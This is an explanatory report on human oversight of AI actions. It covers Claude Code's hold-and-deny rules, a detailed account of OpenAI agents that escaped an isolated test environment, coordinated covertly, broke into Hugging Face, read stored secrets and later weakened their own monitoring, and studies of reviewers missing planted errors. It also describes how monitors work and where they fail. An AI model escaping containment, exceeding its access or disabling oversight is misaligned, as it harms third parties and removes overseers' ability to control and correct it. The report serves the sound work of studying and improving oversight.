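Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. If deleting the wrong one would destroy 199 hours of work and waiting for a human would waste one hour, the system should hold the action whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. If the folder has a backup that takes an hour to restore, the system should hold the action only when that chance is above 50%.

Knight's router kept trading by default, and each minute without a human decision added about $150 million in unwanted positions. According to its current documentation, Claude Code now mostly waits for a human decision, but it often pauses only the action in question.

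| Situation in Claude Code | The action | The rest of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt in manual mode | Waits for an answer | Waits |
| Auto mode: a command to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder | Denied if nobody responds within two minutes | Continues |
| A mode that permits only pre-approved actions | Denied at once | Continues |
| Unattended run that reaches the limit on blocks | Denied | Continues |
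| Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action | Denied | Continues, but can stop after ten responses in a row without a verdict |

The two-minute limit combines two sensible rules. A user who is present can press any key to stop the countdown and take her time. If she is away, the agent leaves the folder where it is and moves on to something else.

Unattended runs are harder to handle. In an earlier engineering account, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ends an unattended run when it reaches the limit on blocks, because there is no user to ask. According to the current documentation, the run continues with the blocked action denied. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but it removes the automatic stop from runs that nobody is watching. The classifier still checks later actions, but it misses some dangerous ones, so an agent that keeps attempting them has more chances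 to do harm. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, covered in the next section, showed the danger of letting unattended agents continue.

Ending the run is therefore the better default when the agent can reach live systems or other people's data. Continuing makes more sense when the agent works on a copy of a project that the user will inspect before using.

### When stopping is dangerous

Holding an action is safe only if the delay causes no harm. An infusion pump that stops whenever its software is uncertain could deprive a patient of a drug she needs. A program that halts halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. In both cases D is large, and the right response may be to continue to a safe point and then stop.

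Stopping also doesn't undo what has already happened. If Knight had disconnected its router after ten minutes, it would still have owned many unwanted shares, and their prices could have fallen further before it sold them. A breaker that blocked all of the firm's trading would have prevented it from selling them.

A partial halt can avoid this. Knight could have blocked orders that increased its unwanted positions while allowing those that reduced them. The invented bank's breaker also lets approvals go out while a manager investigates. Partial halts suit coding agents well because few of their actions are irreversible. Anthropic reports that about 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers are irreversible. Claude itself made this estimate, but even if the true share were several times higher, a system could hold every irreversible action without interrupting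 most of the work.

A system that keeps working after a partial halt may find a worse way to finish the job. In one case at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. A partial halt therefore has to cover the alternatives as well as the original action.

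Partial halts also require people to know which part is faulty. Shutting down Knight's eighth server would have stopped the bad orders and left the other seven running. But the staff didn't know this, and when they tried a targeted fix, they spread the fault to the other servers. Until they knew the cause, disconnecting the whole router would have been safer, even though it would have delayed the orders seven servers were handling correctly.

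## OpenAI's agents in summer 2026: warnings that did not stop the run

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents got out of an isolated test environment, worked together through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first warning that OpenAI's staff noticed came about six weeks before the attack, which gave them far more time to respond than Knight Capital, which lost its money in 45 minutes.

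In this case, overriding the AI would have meant stopping the tests. In the technical report it released on 26 August 2026, OpenAI describes four occasions when staff had reason to consider doing so.

### Four warnings in eight weeks

| 2026 | Warning | Who dealt with it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say |
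| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | On-call response staff | Traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the failure of a shared software service | Incident responders | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving access rights | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

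OpenAI doesn't name the team that noticed the problem in May or say whether it told anyone else. The staff who investigated the June alert also found the message board, so people in at least two parts of the company had seen it by the end of June. Yet in a blog post released with the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company writes that the board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July.

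The June alert came from a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Security teams look for intruders, so tracing the strange activity to the company's own test may have reassured the staff. But the agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, and responders did not discover this until 5 July.

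Press accounts get most of the dates right but can be unclear about early July. CyberScoop, for example, reports that OpenAI took the service offline after it failed on 4 July. The service failed late that day, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, after responders found signs of a break-in.

The failure interrupted the agents by accident, without anyone deciding to stop them. But OpenAI fixed the known security holes and resumed the tests two days later, although it did not understand why its agents were breaking into the service or know that they were working together. The agents had internet access again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart.

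OpenAI reports no internal alert between then and 19 July. It already used AI models to check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

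The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The next day, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents and blocked the test from running. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July.

Missing the warnings in May and June caused further harm. OpenAI found that attempts to probe and exploit the environment increased during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. Letting such a run continue can therefore teach the model to keep making these attempts.

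### The chain from warning to action

A warning leads to an override only if it reaches a named person who is responsible for responding, understands it, and has the authority to act. There also has to be a deadline, with a fallback that takes effect if nobody decides in time.

| Condition | Late May | 27 June | 5 July | 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Held | Held | Held, but only after the failure | Held |
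| Reached someone responsible | Unclear | Held | Held | Held |
| Understood | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly at first |
| Authority to stop the tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Held |
| Deadline and fallback | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The authority row is uncertain because OpenAI writes only that on-call staff "advised" against stopping in June. It doesn't say who made the final decision or whether the staff could have stopped the test themselves. On 5 July responders could clearly shut down the service, but that doesn't show they could keep the tests off. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

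A chain like this can often fail even if each part is fairly reliable. Suppose each of the first four conditions holds 90% of the time, and people then act in time 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the warning stops the run in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases.

If the run halts automatically unless someone clears the alert as false, an unread message or an absent manager leads to a halt. The run continues only if the system generates no warning, or if someone reads the warning and wrongly clears it. The chance of a stop rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.1), or 82%. But unanswered false alarms also halt the run.

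An unwatched dashboard meets only the first condition for oversight. The system generates warnings and displays or stores them, but nobody is responsible for reading them and acting by a set time. Knight's unread emails are an example. An organisation can test its own arrangements by asking what would happen if nobody opened the dashboard for a week. If the system would carry on as before, the dashboard can't prevent anything, though it may help investigators afterwards.

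In OpenAI's June failure, people read the alert, investigated it and let the test continue, so a better display or more people watching might have changed nothing. From 8 to 18 July, the problem arose at an earlier stage, because the monitors most likely to raise an alert were not running. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the days without human monitoring a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure". That is a fair description of mid-July, but it doesn't cover the decision to continue in June.

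### How clear the warnings were at the time

Important warnings are easier to pick out after an attack than before it. OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts its staff handled in May and June, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them pointed to real problems. Many may have been false alarms. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, relaying an Axios report, describes cases that the two companies were reviewing later in 2026, some of which came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. A team that saw one agent leaving notes in May may have had many stranger incidents to review.

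The June alert was also ambiguous. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so a network scan could have seemed like a clumsy attempt at the assigned task. Responders also had no precedent. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

Still, each of the first three warnings showed that something was already wrong, regardless of what happened later. In May, agents had internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. In June, agents meant to work separately were communicating. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and evidence that someone had taken control of the service. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post uses "should have". "Should have" is right for 5 July at least, when the evidence of a break-in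 was no longer ambiguous.

Responders also didn't need to be confident that an alert was serious before pausing a test. By the same formula as for holding a coding agent's action, if only 1 in 200 such alerts comes before a serious break-in, pausing is still worthwhile when the break-in would do more than 199 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. If each pause delays one test by an hour, 199 pauses add up to about eight days of delay. The real attack did far more harm than that, since OpenAI had to rebuild research systems and pause training of its latest models, and Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in.

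That argument works for short pauses that end once someone has checked. Even then, pausing 200 tests to catch one attack could cause alert fatigue.

### Who checked OpenAI's account

Two outside organisations investigated the incident: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 7 to 13 July.

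None of the four warnings falls within those dates. The investigation therefore gives an outside view of what the agents did during the attack, but the history of the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

Critics also object to what OpenAI left out and to the terms it set. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, and concludes that its monitoring was inadequate because it did not learn of the attack until a week later. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wants AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after an accident.

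According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants more access for investigators, who would be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Of these, interviews would help most with the warnings, because the open questions are whether the team in May told anyone and who decided in June that the test could go on.

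Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would help in studying the attack, but they might not include the discussions among staff who received the alerts.

Existing law may not require much disclosure in a case like this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But the requirement applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the breach.

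### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's plan addresses every part of the chain. To generate more warnings, the company now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and tests that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. It is also adding security sensors across its research systems.

The monitors alert security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people who receive them can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

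In June, responders considered whether the test needed to stop and decided it didn't. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false to keep the test running. The network scan and message board were both real, so they would have had to pause the test if the alert counted as severe. OpenAI is also writing rules for severity, and its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

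The two time limits together allow about an hour. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the stored secrets.

CyberScoop reports that unresolved problems will pause work "automatically". In the August plan, people still had to pause it themselves. OpenAI was working on a system to end tests when nobody answers a page, and on tools that let responders stop every test of a given type at once. By late October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, the system could automatically halt affected work in critical cases until someone had investigated. Unlike the 30-minute rule, such a halt doesn't depend on tired people following a procedure at night.

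### A replay and a real test

OpenAI described the expanded monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), released on 29 October. A lightweight first check screens the agents' activity and sends suspicious cases to AI models for closer examination. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first check doesn't flag. Like the random audit of exam marks, this can reveal problems that the first check misses.

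To test the system, OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI ran it, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The company had also improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour while investigating the attack, so the replay doesn't show how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour. Above all, it tests only whether the system would have sent an alert. It can't show how people would have responded, and in June they received an alert and let the test continue.

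On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the system detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

The detection was a clear improvement on a separate case from 18 June, when an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and OpenAI didn't discover it until a review on 11 August. The September stop was also faster than the one on 19 July, but much slower than the new rule allows for a severe alert. Business Today reports that the alert let responders investigate while the run was still under way, although the run had already broken out of its environment.

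OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had rated some of them too low. Some assessments had treated an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for as a sign that it had never escaped. A deadline does little to fix these errors, because an alert rated too low doesn't trigger the 30-minute rule, and a responder who mistakes a real escape for a failed attempt may clear it well within the time limit. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and revised its procedures for responders.

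Outside testing has not settled whether the changes work. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found a number of weaknesses, but they examined the monitoring only up to 21 July, before most of the changes. In October, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents weakened monitoring in two cases while doing routine work. A fallback triggered by an unanswered alert can't help if the alert is never sent, so the system also has to treat a silent monitor as a reason to stop.

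## Grading in Greece and airport X-rays: testing reviewers with planted errors

OpenAI's replay of the July attack tested its monitors but not its staff. An organisation can test its reviewers directly by planting errors in their work and checking whether they catch them. Anthropic did this when it showed its testers dangerous commands. A similar experiment tested teachers with wrong grades.

### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

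Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade. Each teacher saw one student exercise in her own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The exercise came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

The researchers registered their plan in advance. They randomly told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. They also randomly varied the student's work. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, so the 5 was too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct and the work deserved a 2, so the 5 was too high.

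Each teacher then entered her own grade. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between that grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who keeps the 5 has a gap of 3 in either version, and one who corrects it fully has a gap of 0.

| Average gap, in points | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
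|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 suggested, 8 deserved | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 suggested, 2 deserved | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining gap was 22% larger for grades labelled as AI, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the gap for a colleague's grade. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference, although the confidence interval is wide.

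The AI label matters less than the errors that remained under either label. On average, teachers' grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade, about half to two thirds of the original error, even though the list made the fair grade easy to work out. Some teachers may have given credit for effort instead of overlooking the mistake. The experiment had no group that graded the same work without a suggested grade, so it can't show how much of the gap came from seeing the suggested 5.

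The researchers attribute most of the label's effect to a belief that the harsh AI was competent. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers rated the grader only after grading the work, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions.

Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad because the effect appeared only for harsh grades. The article reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, but Goulas and colleagues are more cautious about these comparisons because the differences between groups are uncertain.

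### What a single exercise leaves out

Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment can't show how teachers would review an AI's grades every day. They might become more careful after catching a few mistakes, or less careful after approving a hundred good grades. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Megalokonomou acknowledged this limitation in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), saying that real grading is more complex and involves repeated use of AI tools.

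The teachers also had no deadline, and their grades affected no real students. Outside the experiment, a fair grade is often harder to determine, which could make teachers rely more on either the AI or their own judgement.

The suggested grade was always wrong, so a teacher who distrusted every suggestion would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show how often teachers would override correct grades, or how well they would find mistakes among many correct grades, which is what most reviewers have to do.

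### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%.

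The low-prevalence effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security staff. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in both cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

One reason is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is that they want more evidence before they report a target. Wanting more evidence can be sensible when targets are rare, but a missed bomb is so much worse than an unnecessary bag search that a screener should still act on fairly weak evidence.

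If the same effect holds for people who review AI decisions, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer misses 10% of them, leaving 10. A better AI makes 10 errors and the reviewer misses 30%, leaving 3. The final decisions are better, but the reviewer now catches 7 errors instead of 90. The experiments involved searching images, so the size of the effect could be quite different for someone reading loan files.

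The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Researchers have tried, without success, making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes and only one helped people find more rare targets. That change added short bursts of cases in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

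### Fictional guns in real bags

Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. As a bag goes through the X-ray machine, software sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat. The system then displays a message that the threat was fictional and records whether she detected it.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain that many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

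At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. They would probably find a smaller share of real ones, because some of the planted images were too easy. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a threat at an odd angle or passing through another object, and others showed one where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

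The scores are more useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research in which screeners who detected more planted threats also did better on a separate certification test.

### Better detection or only better measurement

Planted threats could also help screeners find real ones by making threats seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea on students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. Students found more of the Ts in these images when the researchers scattered 50 extra images with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave the answer after each extra image.

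The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. When every planted image contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. In a later version, 80% of the planted images contained one letter and 20% the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often.

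The planted images helped even when people didn't learn the answers, so the main cause seems to be that targets appeared more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, since a person who misses a planted target and never hears about it has no reason to think targets are common.

The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that did not, but the airports may have differed in other ways. The system's performance data are also classified, so the claim is hard to check. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison, though, and a programme with only one reader might still benefit.

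The effect on false alarms is also uncertain. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but their task was so easy that false alarms were rare in every condition. Wolfe and colleagues found an increase with a harder task, in which people searched for guns and knives. Planted threats probably improve detection of similar threats, but nobody has shown how large the benefit is in airports.

### A planted-error test for AI review

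A bank could test the officers who review its AI's loan decisions in the same way. It would first need realistic errors, ideally copies of mistakes revealed by customers' complaints or earlier checks. The confidence score and stated reasons should look like those the AI gives when it makes that mistake. If the bank only changed "approve" to "refuse", the reasons would still support approval, and officers would easily spot the error.

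The planted errors should include wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, since the Greek teachers responded differently to harsh and lenient grades. They should also cover every serious type of mistake the bank knows about. If every planted error involves misread income, officers may get better at checking income but not at noticing that a missed payment belongs to someone else.

The bank would then mix the planted files into the normal queue at random times, with nothing in the file number or layout to distinguish them. Officers talk to each other, so the bank should use each error only a few times.

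A planted refusal must never reach a customer. The safest method is to invent an applicant, or to copy a closed case and change the personal details. The software should block any letter or payment for that file, whatever the officer decides, and notify her that it was a test as soon as she has finished. The bank also has to keep planted files out of the records it uses to train the AI or calculate its refusal rate.

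This method is harder to use in hospitals. A false sepsis alert about a real patient could lead to unnecessary treatment or take a doctor away from someone who needs her, so a hospital should run the test on copied records outside normal care.

Finally, the bank has to count wrong overrides as well as caught errors, which it can do by adding files in which the AI's decision is known to be right. Suppose two officers each review 20 planted errors and 40 correct decisions. The last two columns apply their results to the 1,140 flagged decisions in the earlier loan example, 160 of which were wrong.

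| Invented example | Planted errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Sensitivity (d′) | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 14 of 20 | 2 of 40 | 2.2 | 112 | 49 |
| Officer B | 17 of 20 | 16 of 40 | 1.3 | 136 | 392 |

Officer B catches more errors, so she would rank higher if the bank counted only catches. But she overrides so many correct decisions that the bank would be better off without her review.

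### How much 20 planted errors can show

Officer A caught 14 of the 20 planted errors (70%), but 20 cases are too few to measure her ability precisely. A common method for small samples adds two catches and two misses, which gives 16 out of 24, or 67%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 24), or about 19 percentage points, so her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 86%.

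A pass mark based on so few cases would often give the wrong result. If the bank required 14 catches out of 20, an officer who catches 70% of errors in the long run would fail about 39% of the time, and one who catches 60% would pass about 25% of the time.

Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 80 planted errors, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 320. At one planted error per working day, 80 would take four months and 320 would take well over a year, by which time the officer or the AI may have changed.

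The bank can learn about its whole team much sooner. If 20 officers each review 20 planted errors, the 400 results give the team's catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. That is enough to show whether review works at all or got worse after a software change. The bank could also compare types of error. If the whole team misses one type, the cause is probably the information officers see or the training they receive, so retraining one officer would not fix it.

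### Recognisable tests, extra work and staff trust

If officers can recognise the planted files, the test measures how well they spot fake files instead of how well they catch errors. Before using the files, the bank could mix them with real ones and ask a few experienced officers which are fake. If the officers do better than chance, the planted files need to be more realistic. Some planted errors should appear in simple files. Riz à Porta and colleagues give the same advice about trays of loose items, because screeners who never see a planted threat in those trays might stop paying attention to them.

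Reviewing planted files also takes time. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted images increased the total number of images by a fifth and raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. A bank could plant far fewer, but then it would learn more slowly and might lose any improvement in detection.

The bank can't avoid this trade-off by making planted errors as rare as real ones. If 1% of files contained a planted error, an officer would have to review 8,000 files to see 80. If the bank plants errors more often, officers may become more alert than they would be without the test. The measured catch rate then applies only while the bank keeps planting errors, and only to real errors that resemble the planted ones.

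Officers may see the test as a trap, especially if the bank uses it to discipline them. They could protect themselves by overriding any decision that looks slightly unusual, which would raise their catch rate but also overturn more correct decisions. The bank should tell them in advance that it plants errors, though not when, and explain how it will use the results. Given the margins of error, a low score on 20 cases could justify an offer of training but not a penalty.

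Reviewers may even welcome the test if it is done openly. Becker and colleagues report that baggage screeners found their work more engaging with threat image projection. Without planted errors, someone who reviews hundreds of correct decisions gets little evidence that her attention matters.

Even a good test covers only the kinds of errors that the bank thought to plant. Random audits of unflagged cases, like those proposed for exam grading, can reveal other kinds.

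### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

An easier option is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images of tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice on the first 60 samples, and participants then classified 25 more without it. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up 10 of the first 60.

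In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither statement. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Errors on the type of sample the AI got wrong | With the AI | Afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
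| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figures | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |

The general warning cut these errors by almost half. People who had read it also made fewer errors after the AI was gone, so they were less likely to have learned its mistake. The evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is weak, because the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

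In the first experiment, the information about accuracy didn't seem to make people reject good advice, since all three groups did about equally well on the other samples. But the task was easy because people could see the right answer by comparing two colours. A warning might cause more wrong overrides when the evidence is harder to judge.

A third experiment included people who worked without the AI. They made fewer errors than people who had its advice, even those who had read the warning.

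Megalokonomou told Monash University that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong", and she and her colleagues are developing training that shows teachers when their judgement is likely to fail. Vicente and Matute's results partly support her, because students who knew that the AI made mistakes still sometimes followed its bad advice. The students who received no figures estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice more often than the other groups.

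The warnings did help, though, and they cost almost nothing. The second experiment took people about 14 minutes, so it's unclear whether warnings still work after months of use. A bank could find out by showing a warning to a random half of its officers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 planted errors in each half, or 20 for each of about 30 officers.

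## Which signal fits which decision

A bank that has tested its loan officers still has to choose which cases to send them and what the system should do if nobody reviews a case. The organisations in the earlier sections made these two choices very differently.

| Signal and case | Detects | Misses | Reviewer's time | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score that sets the number of readers (Swedish breast screening) | Images that look suspicious to the AI | Cancers with a low score, unless the only reader sees them | 44% less reading | The result waits for a radiologist |
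| Confidence label (physics grading) | Answers the model doubts | Confident errors, more than half of the large ones | 174 of 1,898 answers | The AI's mark stands |
| Alert on disagreement (German breast screening) | Suspicious areas in images a radiologist cleared | Cancers that both overlook | About 69 extra seconds per alert | The radiologist has to accept or reject the alert |
| Written reasons from the AI (judging tutors' praise) | Claims that conflict with the evidence | Omissions, and reasons that did not produce the output | About 4 extra seconds per judgement | The AI's advice stands |
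| Risk score with a default (Allegheny) | Calls with a high score | Children whose score is too low | A supervisor's approval for each override | The county investigates |
| Sepsis alert (TREWS) | Patients whose records suggest sepsis | About 18% of sepsis cases | About three false alerts for each correct one | Treatment continues as before |
| Circuit breaker (stock markets, coding agents) | An abnormal total, such as repeated blocks | Harm that stays under the limit | None until the restart | The halt holds until its restart condition is met |
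| Security alert (OpenAI's tests) | Unusual network activity | Activity that no monitor covers | An investigation by on-call staff | The tests continued |

The last column doesn't follow from the signal. Allegheny could have given its high scores the opposite default. OpenAI investigated an alert and set it aside in June, then later put a 30-minute limit on alerts of that kind. The choice of cases to review matters just as much. Yorke argues that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent reviewers is not enough.

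### When a review is worth its cost

Five quantities determine whether a person should review a decision. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, c the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects (the catch rate), w the share of right decisions she wrongly overrides (the spoil rate), L the loss from any wrong outcome, and r the cost of one review. Then the average cost of a decision is:

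- without review: p × L
- with review: r + p × (1 − c) × L + (1 − p) × w × L

The second line adds up the review itself, the errors she misses and the right decisions she spoils. It is smaller than the first when:

p > (r + wL) / (cL + wL)

The alert reviewer in the invented loan example corrects 70% of errors and spoils 3% of right decisions. If a review costs 10 euros, the thresholds are:

| Loss from a wrong outcome | Review pays when the chance of an error is above |
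|---|---|
| 20 euros | 73% |
| 1,000 euros | 5.5% |
| 100,000 euros | 4.1% |

If the loss is below about 14 euros, review never pays, even when the AI is certainly wrong.

Raising the stakes from 20 euros to 1,000 greatly lowers the error rate above which review is worthwhile, because the cost of the review becomes small beside the loss. Raising them another hundredfold hardly lowers it further, because the reviewer's own mistakes now cost 100,000 euros each too. The threshold can't fall below w / (c + w), or 4.1%, where c is the share of wrong decisions she fixes and w is the share of right ones she spoils. At that error rate, 41 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. She fixes about 29 of them and spoils about 29 of the others, so review doesn't improve the result, however high the stakes.

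Without the spoil rate, this limit disappears. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the standard cost-loss model, which goes back to work on forecasts in the 1970s, and applies it to AI answers that someone might check before release. In this model, review is worthwhile when p exceeds r / L. At a loss of 100,000 euros, the threshold would be 0.01%, and the bank would review nearly everything. That is correct only if the reviewer catches every error and never creates one.

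*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also derives a limit, using a different model. The model assumes that a reviewed entry has a fixed probability of still being wrong, regardless of p, the chance of an error before review. Review is worthwhile when p exceeds that fixed probability plus r / L, the review cost divided by the loss from an error, so it is never worthwhile when p is below the fixed probability. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits entries with different losses, review costs and reviewers.

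### Applying the rule to the invented bank

About 14% of the flagged loan decisions are wrong, compared with about 0.5% of the others. If each wrong decision loses 1,000 euros, the alert reviewer should check only the flagged files. For the tired reviewer, who catches only 30% of errors, review is worthwhile only when more than 12% of the decisions are wrong, so having her check the flagged files is barely worthwhile.

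The two officers who took the planted-error test had very different results. Officer A caught 70% of the errors and wrongly overrode 5% of the correct decisions, which puts her threshold at 8%. Officer B caught 85% but wrongly overrode 40%, which puts her threshold at 33%. The bank should not send Officer B the flagged files.

Officer A's result is less certain than it looks, mainly because of her spoil rate. If her true catch rate were only 48%, the low end of its plausible range, her threshold would still be 11%. But with two wrong overrides in 40, her true spoil rate could be about 17%, which would raise her threshold to 21%. A bank using this rule should therefore plant plenty of correct decisions along with the errors.

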